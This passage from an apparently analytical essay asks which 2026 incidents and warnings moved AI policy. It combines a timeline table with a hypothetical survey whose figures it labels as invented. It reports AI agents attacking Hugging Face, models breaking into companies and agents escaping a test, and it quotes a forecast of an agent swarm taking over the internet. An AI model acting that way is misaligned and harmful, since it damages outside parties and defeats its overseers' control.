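### Why the causes are hard to separate

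The possible causes arrived almost on top of one another in 2026:

| Date | Incidents and proposals | Politics |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | The AI Futures Project publishes Plan A | |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Two House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act soon after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Late July | Anthropic admits that its models broke into three companies | |
| 12–14 September | Amodei asks for slower development | Trump refuses |
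| 23–25 September | The heads of two AI companies address the UN Security Council | Sanders and Casar introduce their bill; Trump and Xi agree on a safety channel |
| 29 September | OpenAI has just delayed its latest model | Trump and six companies sign the accord |
| 3 November | | Democrats win both chambers of Congress |
| 19–20 November | | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen; Trump announces "joint guardrails" |
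| 30 November–2 December | Anthropic and OpenAI issue new warnings | Sanders demands a pause in the Senate |

The AI Kill Switch Act is the strongest evidence that an incident influenced policymakers. It followed OpenAI's disclosure within days and addresses the failure the disclosure revealed, though its sponsors may already have been working on the bill. By September, officials had heard about several break-ins, Amodei's essay and voters' worries in an election year, and these influences also affected one another. Amodei wrote his essay partly because of the attack on Hugging Face, so any official persuaded by the essay was responding indirectly to the attack.

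A survey could have separated some of these influences. Suppose researchers had asked congressional aides in June and again in October whether they supported a verified joint pause, and that support had risen from 40 to 60 percent among those who had read AI 2027 and from 30 to 45 percent among the others (these figures are invented). The non-readers' 15-point rise could not have come from reading the scenario. The readers' rise was five points larger, perhaps because reading AI 2027 had led them to see the attack as the start of something worse, or perhaps because people who choose to read about AI also follow the news about it more closely. The 15-point rise common to both groups would still combine the effects of the incidents, the companies' warnings and the election.

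The distinction between incidents and scenarios as influences on officials is partly artificial. The attack on Hugging Face did little damage, and the obvious remedy for agents that escape from a test is a better test or a kill switch. To support a pause, an official must also believe something about what more capable agents would do next. Amodei offered such a prediction when he wrote that within six to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This was in effect a very short scenario forecast, and the president said no within a day.
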